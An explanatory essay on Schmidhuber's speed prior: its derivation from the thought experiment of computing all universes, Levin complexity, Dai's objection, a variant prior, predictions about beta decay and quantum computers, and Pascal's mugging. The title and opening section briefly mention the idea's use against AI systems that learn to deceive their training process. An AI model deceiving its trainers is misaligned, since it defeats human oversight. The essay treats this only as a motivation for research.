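# Schmidhuber's speed prior, from computable universes to deceptive AI systems

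## Solomonoff's prior and the Great Programmer

A prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to data before any evidence is in. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, described the speed prior in 2000 and published it in 2002 at COLT, a machine learning theory conference. It belongs to a family of priors that treat computer programs as possible explanations of what one observes. Ray Solomonoff's prior, which dates from the 1960s, favours data that a short program can produce. Schmidhuber's also considers how long the computation takes, and assigns low probability to data that are slow to produce. Other writers have since used the idea to discount hypotheses involving astronomically large stakes, or to try to keep AI systems from learning to deceive the process that trains them.

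### Programs as hypotheses

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber offers 250 as the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial n⁵ − 5n⁴ − 15n³ + 125n² − 224n + 120 produces all five numbers for n = 1 to 5. An intelligence test would probably mark the answer wrong. It fits the data, but the rule behind it is needlessly complicated, and Solomonoff wanted a precise account of that judgement.

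We can write the observations as a string of bits, x. A hypothesis about x is a program that prints x and keeps printing, and the bits it prints after x are its prediction. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops.

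The first million binary digits of pi look like coin tosses. A program that contains the whole list needs about a million bits. A program that calculates the digits from a formula might need only a thousand, in which case the Kolmogorov complexity of the list is at most a thousand bits. The complexity depends on the machine, but only up to a constant, because adding a fixed-length translator to a program for one machine lets it run on another. Few strings compress this well. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

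The Solomonoff prior, M, turns program length into probability. Imagine feeding the machine a program made of coin tosses. A particular program p turns up with probability 2 to the minus its length, and M(x) adds up these chances:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another and the sum cannot exceed one. A thousand-bit program that prints the digits of pi guarantees them a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while a sequence of a million coin tosses would typically get about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x), so if x is a long run of pi's digits, the correct next digits are much more probable than any others. As Schmidhuber recounts in *The New AI* (2003), Solomonoff showed that if the data come from any probability distribution that a program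 can calculate, predictions from M converge on the true probabilities as observations accumulate.

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) nevertheless objects to two features of M. The first is that M is not computable. Calculating M(x) means finding every program that eventually prints x, and a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x later. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards the correct value, but no general procedure can determine how long is long enough.

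M also gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, such as the million digits of pi starting at place 10^(10^100), a number with more zeros than there are atoms in the visible universe. The program for these digits needs only a few extra bits to specify the starting place, so on the scale of M they are hardly less probable than the first million digits. Yet known methods would need something like 10^(10^100) steps to reach them. Schmidhuber objects that this does not match anyone's intuitive notion of simplicity.

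Computing M is a practical problem, and statisticians have workarounds, such as restricting the search to a manageable class of models, though Schmidhuber finds these ad hoc. The complaint about slow data rests on intuition, and a reader who equates simplicity with a short description need not share it. Including running time in the definition therefore requires a further argument, which Schmidhuber found in a thought experiment about whoever might be running the universe.

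### One program for all universes

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, supposed that a Great Programmer wrote a program that runs all possible universes on a big computer. "Possible" here means computable, so each universe moves forward in discrete time steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at any step. Its history is therefore a string, which has a Kolmogorov complexity like any other string.

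Schmidhuber argues that running every universe takes less information than running just one, even if the aim is only to produce ours. By the same counting argument as before, almost all histories are incompressible, so a program for one arbitrarily chosen universe must be about as long as its history, including all the noise. A program that generates and runs all programs is very short, but it requires far more computation. Because it doesn't select a universe, it also gives no information about which one an inhabitant is in.

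There are infinitely many programs and some never finish, so the computer cannot run them one after another. Dovetailing solves this by alternating between them. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Program k therefore gets one step in 2ᵏ, and the computer eventually computes every moment of every computable universe.

Dovetailing is less wasteful than it looks, as Schmidhuber showed in 2000 with the string 1111… Listing all strings in order of length reaches n ones in a row only at around the 2ⁿ-th entry. The dovetailer takes a number of steps proportional to n, because some fixed program prints ones at a steady rate and always receives the same share of the time. That share may be tiny, since program number k is slowed by a factor of roughly 2ᵏ, but the slowdown does not grow with the length of the output.

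In 1997, Schmidhuber did not take computation time into account when assigning probabilities to universes. He wrote that the Great Programmer "does not worry about computation time", and that creatures inside a universe run on local time and don't notice how long it takes to compute. He used Solomonoff's prior unmodified to estimate whether a short program runs our own universe, and concluded that one probably does, since our history could have been far noisier than it is. His brother Christof, a theoretical physicist, was dissatisfied that the paper left out computation time, and Schmidhuber credits Christof's remarks with triggering the part of his later work that deals with it.

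Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, noticed that the ideas in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper closely matched those in a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark, although neither cited the other, and promised a new mailing list for the subject. The invitation, Dai (1998), *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, went out the same day, 15 January 1998, and proposed discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. One suggested question was what would make a reasonable prior for the universe one is in. Schmidhuber's paper was one of three starting texts.

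Much of the theory first appeared on the everything-list, and some passages of *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* began as replies to other members. Schmidhuber (2000) announced that longer work to the list on 6 December 2000, in *on formally describable universes and measures*. The announcement of the COLT paper followed in August 2002.

### The argument from limited resources

Any answer to Dai's question has to give some universes more weight than others. Tegmark had suggested weighting all mathematical structures equally, but Schmidhuber points out that there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have the same positive probability. His case for weighting universes by computing time starts with randomness. Drawing a universe from a prior seems to require a source of true randomness, which by definition has no compact explanation. Running all the programs removes the need for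 a random draw, but it takes time, and an account of the world built on explicit computation has to accept the limits of computation. If time matters at all, he sees no reason to stop at the usual cut-offs, such as requiring polynomial running times, which he calls somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose the Great Programmer has vast resources, perhaps more than our universe permits, but is still bound by the limits of computability. Schmidhuber writes that in that position he would choose the fastest way of simulating everything, which he calls FAST. It refines dovetailing by giving shorter programs more time, and works in phases, each of which takes about twice as much computation as the one before.

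An observer inside one of the simulated universes can infer from its own existence that the resources have been enough to compute at least one copy of it. The observer does not know which phase the run has reached, or whether the Programmer is interested in observers, who may be accidental by-products of a search for something else.

Schmidhuber thinks it reasonable for the observer to give infinitely late phases zero probability, since no programmer bound by computability could reach them. For phases that come after a finite time, the chance that anyone undertakes a search "tends to decrease with growing search costs". This leads him to the postulate behind the speed prior, which concerns all the data that the most efficient way of computing everything cannot produce within time t. The total probability of these data is inversely proportional to t, so making t a thousand times larger divides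 it by a thousand. This total covers the whole class of slow data and may be divided among a huge number of strings.

### What the argument takes for granted

Mathematics supports one step in this argument, that a single procedure can run all programs and still produce each output as quickly as that output's fastest program, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber adapted this result from Leonid Levin's work on optimal search. The further claim that an observer should reason as though such a procedure were producing the world depends on several assumptions.

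The most important assumption is that the universe is computable. Solomonoff needed only the probabilities to be computable, and the data could be arbitrarily random. Under the speed prior, the data come from a deterministic computation, an assumption Schmidhuber calls "more radical and stronger". He later tied it to a thesis of the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who proposed that the universe is itself a computation, for instance on a grid of simple cells. Schmidhuber argues that no physical evidence contradicts the assumption and that scientists should not assume more than ordinary computability without need. These arguments make it a respectable working hypothesis, but they are weak support for building it into a prior, where it affects every later inference.

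Someone on the everything-list raised the difficulty within two weeks. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, quotes a message objecting that the new prior makes random strings far more improbable than necessary, giving n random bits a probability of about 2⁻²ⁿ where earlier priors give about 2⁻ⁿ. Such a string has no program much shorter than itself, which contributes one factor of 2⁻ⁿ, and FAST reaches programs of that length only in phases that take about 2ⁿ steps, which contributes another. Schmidhuber replied that even the priors most favourable to truly random universes give them vanishing probability, and that his merely predicts a fast generator behind the apparent noise. Dai (2000) reproduces this reply in a further message under the same title.

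This is correct for any single random universe, but it does not answer the objection. There are close to 2ⁿ random strings of length n, so together they keep a substantial share of the probability under M. Under the speed prior, their total probability is only about 2⁻ⁿ, so someone who starts from this prior has almost ruled out randomness before seeing any evidence.

The Programmer's efficiency is also an assumption, and Schmidhuber claims only that a shortage of resources "seems plausible". The meaning of "most efficient" depends on the Programmer's computer, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. On a computer that could split into parallel copies whenever it read a new bit of program, many strings would take far less time to compute than on an ordinary Turing machine, and this would change the prior.

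The argument supports a probability that falls as computing time t rises, but it doesn't single out 1/t, because 1/t², 1/√t and 1/log t fall as well. In *Speed Prior*, a later Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber appeals to everyday experience, saying that most data on one's own computer take microseconds to compute, some take seconds or hours, and very few take days. This is evidence that the probability falls, but little evidence of how fast. Taken literally, with a microsecond as the minimum, 1/t would mean that only about one file in 86 billion takes more than a day to compute, and he gives no file counts to check this against.

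A better reason for 1/t is that it fits FAST. Each phase takes twice as much computing time as the last and gets half the probability, so no extra constant is needed. Although every run is finite, the average computing time under 1/t is infinite, because the doubling of the time exactly cancels the halving of the probability. A slightly steeper curve would make the average finite, and an observer who thinks the Programmer has limited computing time might prefer one. The 2003 restatement of the postulate is looser, with the total "at most" inversely proportional to t. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, go further and use "speed prior" for essentially any distribution that puts low probability on strings that are not efficiently computable. They also propose a variant of their own.

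## How the speed prior assigns probabilities

The 1/t postulate fixes the total probability of all data that is slow to compute. The probability of a single string depends on when FAST first produces it and on the lengths of the programs that print it.

### FAST and Levin complexity

In phase i, FAST runs every program p of length l(p) ≤ i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps. In phase 3, for example, the two one-bit programs get four steps each, the four two-bit programs get two and the eight three-bit programs get one, for a total of 24. Filan and colleagues give the general total as i × 2ⁱ, so once i is large, each phase takes only slightly more than twice as many steps as the one before. FAST restarts the programs in every phase, which repeats earlier work, but all the earlier phases together take only about as many steps as the current one.

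FAST slows short programs far less than plain dovetailing does. A 20-bit program comes after more than a million shorter ones, so plain dovetailing slows it by a factor of more than 2^1,000,000. FAST gives the same program one step in about 21 million when it first runs, and that share shrinks only slowly afterwards.

A program that needs t steps to print x manages it in phase i if 2^(i − l(p)) is at least t, or in other words if i is at least l(p) + log₂ t. The smallest value of this sum is the Levin complexity of x:

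Kt(x) = the minimum of l(p) + log₂ t(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number, is the phase in which x first appears. One more bit of program length counts as much as doubling the running time. In the earlier example of the million digits of pi that start at place 10^(10^100), the short program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is more than 10¹⁰⁰ by known methods, because it runs for so long. A program that simply contains the digits needs about a million bits and a million steps, for a total of about 1,000,020. Unless someone finds a much faster way to compute these digits, they are therefore no simpler by this measure than a million coin tosses.

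### From phases to probabilities

Schmidhuber defines the speed prior as

The speed prior assigns a string x the probability S(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁱ × (Σ 2^(−l(p))), where the outer sum runs over all phases i and the inner sum runs over the programs p, of length l(p), whose output begins with x in phase i.

The inner sum is the formula for M without the slow and long programs, and it rises towards M(x) as i increases. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one, so S(x) is a weighted average of these sums, with the early phases counting most.

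Suppose that programs A and B both print x. A is 10 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps, while B is 20 bits long and takes 32 steps. Length alone favours A by a factor of 2¹⁰. In FAST, however, A first finishes in phase 50 and B in phase 25. A program that finishes in one phase also finishes in every later one, so A contributes 2⁻¹⁰ × (2⁻⁵⁰ + 2⁻⁵¹ + …) = 2⁻⁵⁹ to S(x), and B contributes 2⁻²⁰ × (2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁶ + …) = 2⁻⁴⁴. B's contribution is therefore 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as large as A's.

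By the same calculation, any program of length l and running time t contributes about 2^(1 − 2l)/t. Length counts twice because a shorter program gets more steps in each phase and carries more weight once it finishes. Doubling the running time halves the contribution, but adding one bit to the program divides it by four.

Schmidhuber also describes a coin-tossing version, which he calls GUESS. It tosses a coin until it lands heads, then allows a universal machine 2ⁿ steps, where n is the number of tosses. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply one and halves the time limit. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. To run program B, the tosses must produce its 20 bits, which has probability 2⁻²⁰. Supplying them halves the limit 20 times, so B gets its 32 steps only if the first head took at least 25 tosses, which has probability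 2⁻²⁴. The product is 2⁻⁴⁴, as before.

Reading a bit takes a single run hardly any time, but GUESS halves the time limit at each bit to imitate FAST, which has to run both the program with a 0 in that place and the one with a 1, and divides the time between them.

### What happens to slow programs

Schmidhuber's Theorem 6.1 applies to any infinite string whose first n bits some program prints within f(n) steps. Let g(n) be a running time that grows faster, so that f(n)/g(n) goes to zero. As n grows, the probability that the first n bits get from programs needing at least g(n) steps becomes negligible next to the probability they get from programs needing at most f(n). This is because the slow programs together contribute at most a constant divided by g(n), while the fast program alone contributes a fixed amount divided by f(n).

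That fixed amount can be extremely small, because it depends on the length of the fast program. For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps, competing with programs that take n³, the bound on the ratio is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰/n, which is uninformative until there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits of data. The theorem also doesn't apply to a competitor that is always a thousand times slower, since its running time grows at the same rate.

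Schmidhuber concludes that, given a long observation x, we should predict the continuation y with the smallest Kt(xy). This result applies in the limit, and for short data S can give a different prediction. A 10-bit program that needs 2²⁰ steps has a Kt value of 30, against 25 for program B, yet it contributes 32 times as much to S because length counts twice in S.

### Beta decay

A free neutron eventually decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, a process called beta decay. Physicists generally regard the moment of decay as random, but it should not be if our universe is drawn from S. Schmidhuber predicts that a pseudorandom generator, a short and fast program whose output only looks random, determines when neutrons decay, even those far apart. He expects something similar in measurements on entangled particles. In the Serious Science lecture he repeats the prediction about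 beta decay and also predicts that large-scale quantum computing will not work well. He suggests that evidence may be lacking mainly because nobody has looked for it systematically.

A search for the generator could fail even if Schmidhuber is right. Its output could look as random as the digits of pi, and gaps in the data would make the pattern harder to recognize. The sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 100 is easy to continue, but hard to identify from only 7, 19, 54 and 57. Running candidate generators the way FAST does would find the right one about as quickly as possible, but nobody can say in advance how long that would take. Schmidhuber even considers that the algorithm computing our universe might somehow be protected against discovery. Finding a generator would strongly support his prediction, but it is hard to say what would count against it, as he acknowledges.

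### Dai's objection

Wei Dai thought the prediction resulted from a flaw in the prior: S assigns a random n-bit string a probability of about 2⁻²ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ. Dai explained the consequence with two programs. Program X contains the laws of our universe and reads a new input bit whenever it has to determine a random event. Program Y contains the same laws but uses the rest of its input as a pseudorandom generator to produce those bits. X is presumably a little shorter than Y.

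Suppose that Y is 50 bits longer than X and that a suitable generator takes another 100 bits, and ignore any difference in running time. After n random events, X has 2ⁿ possible continuations. M divides the probability of each by 2ⁿ, so their total stays the same, and X remains at least 2⁵⁰ times as probable as Y however many events occur. S divides the probability of each by 4ⁿ, so the total shrinks by a factor of 2ⁿ. Y with its generator has 150 extra bits, which reduce its probability under S by a fixed factor of 2³⁰⁰. It overtakes X after 300 random events, and after 1,000 it is 2⁷⁰⁰ times as probable.

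Dai concluded that "each new bit of information should cost a factor of 2, not 4". With a factor of 4, Dai added, it would be possible in theory to compute the entire history of the universe from the information in a single tea leaf. The figures above make this plausible. There are about 2¹⁰¹ generators of up to 100 bits, and a wrong one would typically match 200 apparently random bits with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so 200 bits from the leaf would almost certainly identify the right one. Schmidhuber might accept this implication, since he hopes for this kind of discovery, but it is a strong conclusion to draw from a prior before anyone has examined neutrons for evidence.

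Schmidhuber's reply that S merely predicts a fast generator came before Dai compared X and Y, and it does not address that comparison. Two later messages come closer to addressing it. A list member had proposed replacing FAST with a procedure that gives long programs much more time. This would be efficient on a self-copying computer, and the resulting prior would satisfy the 1/t postulate without making all randomness pseudorandom. Schmidhuber answered that FAST computes each universe as quickly as its fastest program does, up to a constant factor, and that the alternative does not. He rejected the self-copying computer because endless copying leads to uncountable sets, which he considers unnecessary for explaining the world.

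Schmidhuber (2001) gave a fuller argument in *Computing Randomness*. Each new bit of a truly random history takes at least twice as long to compute as the whole history before it, while the fastest nonrandom histories can be computed at a steady rate. An observer in a long history is therefore probably in one of the fast ones.

FAST has to compute both continuations of every random history, so each new bit doubles the work but also doubles the number of histories produced.

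S divides the probability among the histories, then reduces each history's share again for the time needed to compute all the others. This is reasonable if a single Programmer computes every history on one ordinary computer and may stop at any time. If only a universe's own running time counts against it, there is no reason for the second reduction. Schmidhuber's argument explains where the factor of 4 comes from, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that FAST is producing the world.

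### A variant that counts length once

Filan and colleagues propose a prior that removes the second reduction. They call it S_Kt, and define it as

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p))/t(p, x), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Programs A and B now contribute 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻²⁵, so B's lead grows from a factor of 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵, because B's extra length reduces its contribution by less. A random string of n bits gets a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ divided by a polynomial in n, which is close to what Dai wanted. X stays ahead of Y as long as the two take similar amounts of time, and the argument for pseudorandom beta decay no longer holds.

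Filan and colleagues prove that their variant keeps the two properties they think justify the name "speed prior". Slow programs become negligible in the sense of Theorem 6.1, and the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t.

The second result depends on what t measures. Filan and colleagues count the steps of one program running alone. This fits Schmidhuber's 2003 wording, in which the postulate covers data that cannot be computed in time t "by any method". In his 2000 wording, t is the time FAST needs while also running all the other programs. Random strings then count as slow data, so the factor of 4 follows from the 2000 wording but not from the 2003 wording.

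### How well the priors predict

Schmidhuber had argued that S predicts well when the data come from S itself or from a similar but less efficient process. Filan and colleagues wanted guarantees for other data. Their predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and always makes the guess with the lowest expected loss, where each loss is between 0 and 1. They compare it with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities and has an expected total loss of L after n bits.

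If a program can estimate the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time, using S_Kt to predict n bits adds at most 2D + 2√(LD) to the ideal predictor's loss L, where D grows no faster than log n. On a deterministic sequence the ideal predictor makes no mistakes, so L is zero and the number of errors grows at most like log n. On noisy data L can grow in proportion to n, and the extra loss then grows at most like √(n log n). For a million bits, log n is about 20 and √(n log n) is about 4,500, and the bounds are these values multiplied by constants that depend on the source.

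Schmidhuber's own prior, S, has the same logarithmic guarantee for deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. Such a program has a fixed length, so counting it twice adds only a constant to the loss. With random data, the program has to include the random bits, so its length grows with n. The same proof then allows an extra loss proportional to n and gives no useful guarantee. Filan and colleagues left open whether S predicts random data well, but suspected that it does not.

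Counting length twice roughly squares the probability of each sequence, which might lead to bad predictions. For a coin that lands heads two times in three, it would turn odds of two to one into four to one. This does no harm if all errors are equally bad, because heads is the better prediction either way. But if missing a tail is three times as bad as missing a head, the best prediction is tails, and a predictor using odds of four to one will keep predicting heads. This argument is rough because it ignores smaller factors that could matter from one bit to the next.

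### Computable but not practical

S is computable because, after k phases of FAST, the remaining phases can add at most 2⁻ᵏ to S(x), so we know when to stop. No number of phases gives a comparable limit for M(x). Filan and colleagues use the limit on S(x) to show that one can approximate it to any accuracy in time exponential in the length of x. A string of 100 bits may have a probability as low as about 2⁻²⁰⁰, so this method needs some 200 phases, or more than 10⁶² steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps.

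Their own prior is even harder to compute. It penalises long programs less, so the contribution remaining after k phases may shrink only about as fast as 1/k, and their method for computing the prior takes doubly exponential time. Even for ten bits, the method could need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

| | Schmidhuber's S | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of one program, up to a constant | 2^(−2l)/t | 2^(−l)/t |
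| Time to approximate, any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on sequences computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
| Loss guarantee on deterministic polynomial-time sequences | about log n errors | about log n errors |
| Loss guarantee on random data with probabilities estimable in polynomial time | left open | extra loss of about √(n log n) |

No method can compute either prior in polynomial time in general. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. A program could generate this sequence in polynomial time, so the predictor should make only about log n errors on it. But it would be wrong on every bit, which is a contradiction.

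The polynomial time in the table can still be very long because it includes a constant factor of about 2^(2l), where l is the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence quickly. This factor is about a trillion for a 20-bit program and 2²⁰⁰ for a 100-bit program.

Filan and colleagues leave practical applications to future work. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber had some success using a search procedure very similar to GUESS to find the weights of a neural network from a small set of training examples. On several toy problems, the network generalised far better than networks trained by conventional methods. The procedure limited running times and used an assembler-like language instead of raw bits. It only had to find a program that solved the task, without adding up the contributions of all the others.

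## Costly universes and Pascal's mugging

If our universe comes from S, a hypothesis about it is less likely to be true the more computation it needs. In the abstract of the COLT paper, alongside the prediction about beta decay, Schmidhuber therefore predicts that the universe will not get many times older than it is now and that large-scale quantum computation will not work well.

### How long the universe will last

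Each phase of FAST is twice as long and half as probable as the one before, so a run that has reached the present will reach the n-th phase from now with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. If every moment of history takes about equally long to compute, n more phases multiply the age of the universe by 2ⁿ. Schmidhuber therefore gives the universe a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far, and a probability of zero of lasting forever. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 14 trillion years is at most about one in a thousand.

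The bound also holds if later moments take longer to compute, as they might in an expanding universe. It can fail if the early history was much harder to compute than the rest and we are still in that early period. Schmidhuber admits that nobody can verify the prediction, and the universe would have to last trillions of years before its survival counted seriously against the prediction.

### Why quantum computers should fail

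Describing n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, and a single operation can change all of them. Every known general method for simulating this on an ordinary computer takes exponentially many steps. S measures time on an ordinary universal machine, so computing a world with a working 1,000-qubit computer would seem to take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which limits that world's prior probability to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

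In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber attributes the heavy computation to "interfering parallel universes" and narrows the prediction. He says that machines that simulate other quantum systems may work well, as may adiabatic machines, which change a system slowly until it settles into the answer. He expects trouble with universal machines, which could break cryptographic codes. These exemptions are hard to reconcile with the reason for the prediction. In theory, an ideal adiabatic machine can run any quantum algorithm with only a polynomial slowdown, and some quantum systems are as hard to simulate as any quantum computation.

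The prediction also requires new physics. In the comments on *So You Think Quantum Computing Is Bunk?*, a reader hopes to keep all the usual quantum interference but rule out exponential speedups. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that if the interference is there, quantum computing is possible, because it is conceptually the double-slit experiment with many particles. For the prediction to hold, quantum mechanics would have to fail somewhere between the experiments that confirm it and a large quantum computer.

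### Quantum computers in late 2026

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers spread one logical qubit over many physical ones. Below a certain physical error rate, adding qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a logical qubit on a Quantinuum machine using 13, 37 and then 73 physical qubits. The error rate per correction cycle fell from 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and then to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs.

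Quantum mechanics shows no sign of failing here as the system grows, but none of this takes much computation to simulate. Storing a qubit requires only Clifford operations, a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. The logical gates in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), an experiment with 107 physical qubits, also require only Clifford operations.

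*Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (Perlin, He and colleagues, 2026) went beyond Clifford operations and ran whole algorithms. Circuits with up to eight logical qubits did about as well as the same circuits without error correction. The largest, with twelve logical qubits, still did better than random guessing. But a laptop can easily handle the 4,096 numbers needed to describe a state of twelve qubits.

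Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take far more. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) puts the requirement at about 1,330 logical qubits and a billion Toffoli gates (three-qubit operations), with error rates below 10⁻¹³. Perlin and colleagues' logical T gates, a basic ingredient of such operations, fail about three times in a thousand. If the twelvefold improvement continued, Lavasani and colleagues would need eight more steps, and about 800 physical qubits per logical qubit, to get the error rate below 10⁻¹³ for storage alone. Other designs may need fewer physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 22,593 qubits of a type that suppresses some errors by itself could break RSA-2048 in about three days.

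Quantum computers without full error correction have produced more dramatic comparisons with classical machines. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 61 qubits to collect a set of samples in 19 seconds. They estimated that a supercomputer would need more than a century to do the same.

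Such estimates assume a particular classical method, and people often find better ones. In July, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had performed a trustworthy computation beyond the reach of leading classical methods. Others soon calculated the exact probabilities of the samples classically. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) then used eight graphics processors to match or beat the speed of two related experiments, and produced higher-quality samples.

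Even without a shortcut, a century of supercomputer time would hardly change the probability under S. A program that updates each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe once takes at least 10⁸⁰ steps, and Sedrakyan and colleagues' samples would add only about 10²⁷ operations.

An error-corrected machine with many hundreds of logical qubits could count strongly against S if it reliably ran a variety of algorithms that have no cheap classical substitute. Factoring is an attractive test because anyone can check the answer by multiplication, but classical factoring is also improving. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring the 896-bit challenge number of that name in September with the AI model Claude. Known classical methods are usually estimated to need around 10³⁴ operations to factor RSA-2048, which is again tiny beside 10⁸⁰. A program could therefore factor the number classically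 and insert the answer wherever a quantum computer seemed to find it. Such a program would be contrived and need extra bits, but a single factorisation would not rule it out. Success on many unrelated problems would be harder to imitate. Continued failure to build such a machine would be only weak evidence for S unless physicists traced the failure to a limit in nature rather than to engineering.

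### Pascal's mugging

A penalty on computation might also help with decisions where the stakes are enormous. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are shorthand for repeated operations. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, yet a short program can specify it. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, a length-based prior gives it a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the product of that and 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous. Unless other possibilities cancel the threat exactly, an agent that maximises expected value should apparently pay.

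The mugging works only if the stakes are very large. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that a story that takes more than 332 bits to describe is improbable enough to offset 10¹⁰⁰ lives. To offset 10^(10^100) lives, it would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits. The problem also arises without a mugger, because a sum over all hypotheses does not converge to an expected value if the stakes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

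Yudkowsky considered penalising computations that need a lot of time and memory, and wrote in 2007: "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?"

Schmidhuber's postulate supports part of the claim that S solves the problem. Suppose that simulating N people takes at least N steps. It follows from the postulate that all the histories that simulate N people have a total prior probability of at most about 1/N. The expected number of deaths is then at most about N × 1/N = 1, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

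The limit is less reassuring once we account for the computation already done. If our world has run for T steps, the chance that it continues to N steps is about T/N, by the same reasoning as for the lifetime of the universe. This caps the expected loss at about T deaths, divided by four for every bit that the mugger's story adds to the program. With T = 10⁸⁰ and 100 extra bits, the cap is still about 6 × 10¹⁹ deaths. It takes 133 extra bits to bring it below one. The story may well need that many, but then the threat is negligible because of the story's length. The time penalty only stops the expected loss from growing with N.

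The expected number of deaths can also be infinite when threats of every size are added up. The postulate allows a probability of about 2^(−k−1) for computations of between 2ᵏ and 2^(k+1) steps. If at least 2ᵏ people die in each of these computations, each value of k can contribute half an expected death, and k has no upper limit.

Whether the total is infinite depends on the programs. A program of length l that kills a fixed number of people and stops contributes at most 2^(1 − 2l), and the contributions of all such programs have a finite sum. A program that creates and kills another victim at every step, for as long as it runs, contributes 2^(−2l) in every phase from phase l onwards, so its total is infinite. GUESS has an unbounded expected running time for the same reason, as Schmidhuber remarks. If paying and refusing both have an infinite expected loss, comparing them doesn't show which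 is better. A steeper prior, such as 1/t², would make both the expected loss and the expected running time finite.

All of this assumes that larger stakes require more computation. The mugger could instead threaten one person with a harm 3↑↑↑↑3 times as bad as death. Simulating one victim need not take more steps as this multiplier rises, so S does not limit the expected harm if we accept that a harm could be that bad. One could argue that a mind would need more computation to suffer more, but that would be an additional assumption about minds and value, not part of S.

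### Are costly worlds less likely?

Yudkowsky doubted that the penalty was true. A coarse simulation of one person's mind takes exponentially less computation than real quantum physics. He questioned whether that person should therefore conclude that the physics is probably fake, or that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop".

S does not automatically favour the backdrop. If the backdrop reduced the computation needed to simulate the world from 10⁸⁰ steps to 10³⁰, the saving would offset only 83 extra bits of program, because S counts program length twice. A backdrop that matched every telescope observation would probably need many more. The quantum case is more serious because the saving grows with every particle. If simulating 1,000 entangled particles takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, avoiding that simulation would offset 500 extra bits.

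A commenter on Paul Christiano's post *Efficient Induction* called the speed prior "flat-out falsified by the observed extreme computational cost of physics". But physicists have observed only that laws which seem to require a lot of computation make accurate predictions. A defender of the speed prior can say that a program needing less computation imitates these laws wherever anyone has checked. However, the imitation has to become more elaborate with each successful experiment. The defence also assumes that our best physics fails somewhere beyond what has been tested, and the only reason given for expecting this is the speed prior itself.

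Christiano wanted to favour efficient hypotheses without making known physics look so unlikely. In his scheme, one program produces the initial state of the universe and another produces a circuit, a network of elementary operations that computes each moment from the one before. The prior penalises the length of these programs plus the logarithm of the running time or of the circuit's size, so doubling the size of the universe adds one bit to the penalty.

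A penalty of one bit per doubling is itself a factor of 1/N, though Christiano considers the speed prior "much worse". The main difference is what counts as a step. Christiano proposes using quantum circuits, because he thinks an ordinary computer almost certainly can't simulate the universe in polynomial time. With quantum operations as the unit, known physics takes far fewer steps to simulate, and a large quantum computer would be no surprise. The mugger still faces about the same limit as under S, since simulating N people takes at least N operations.

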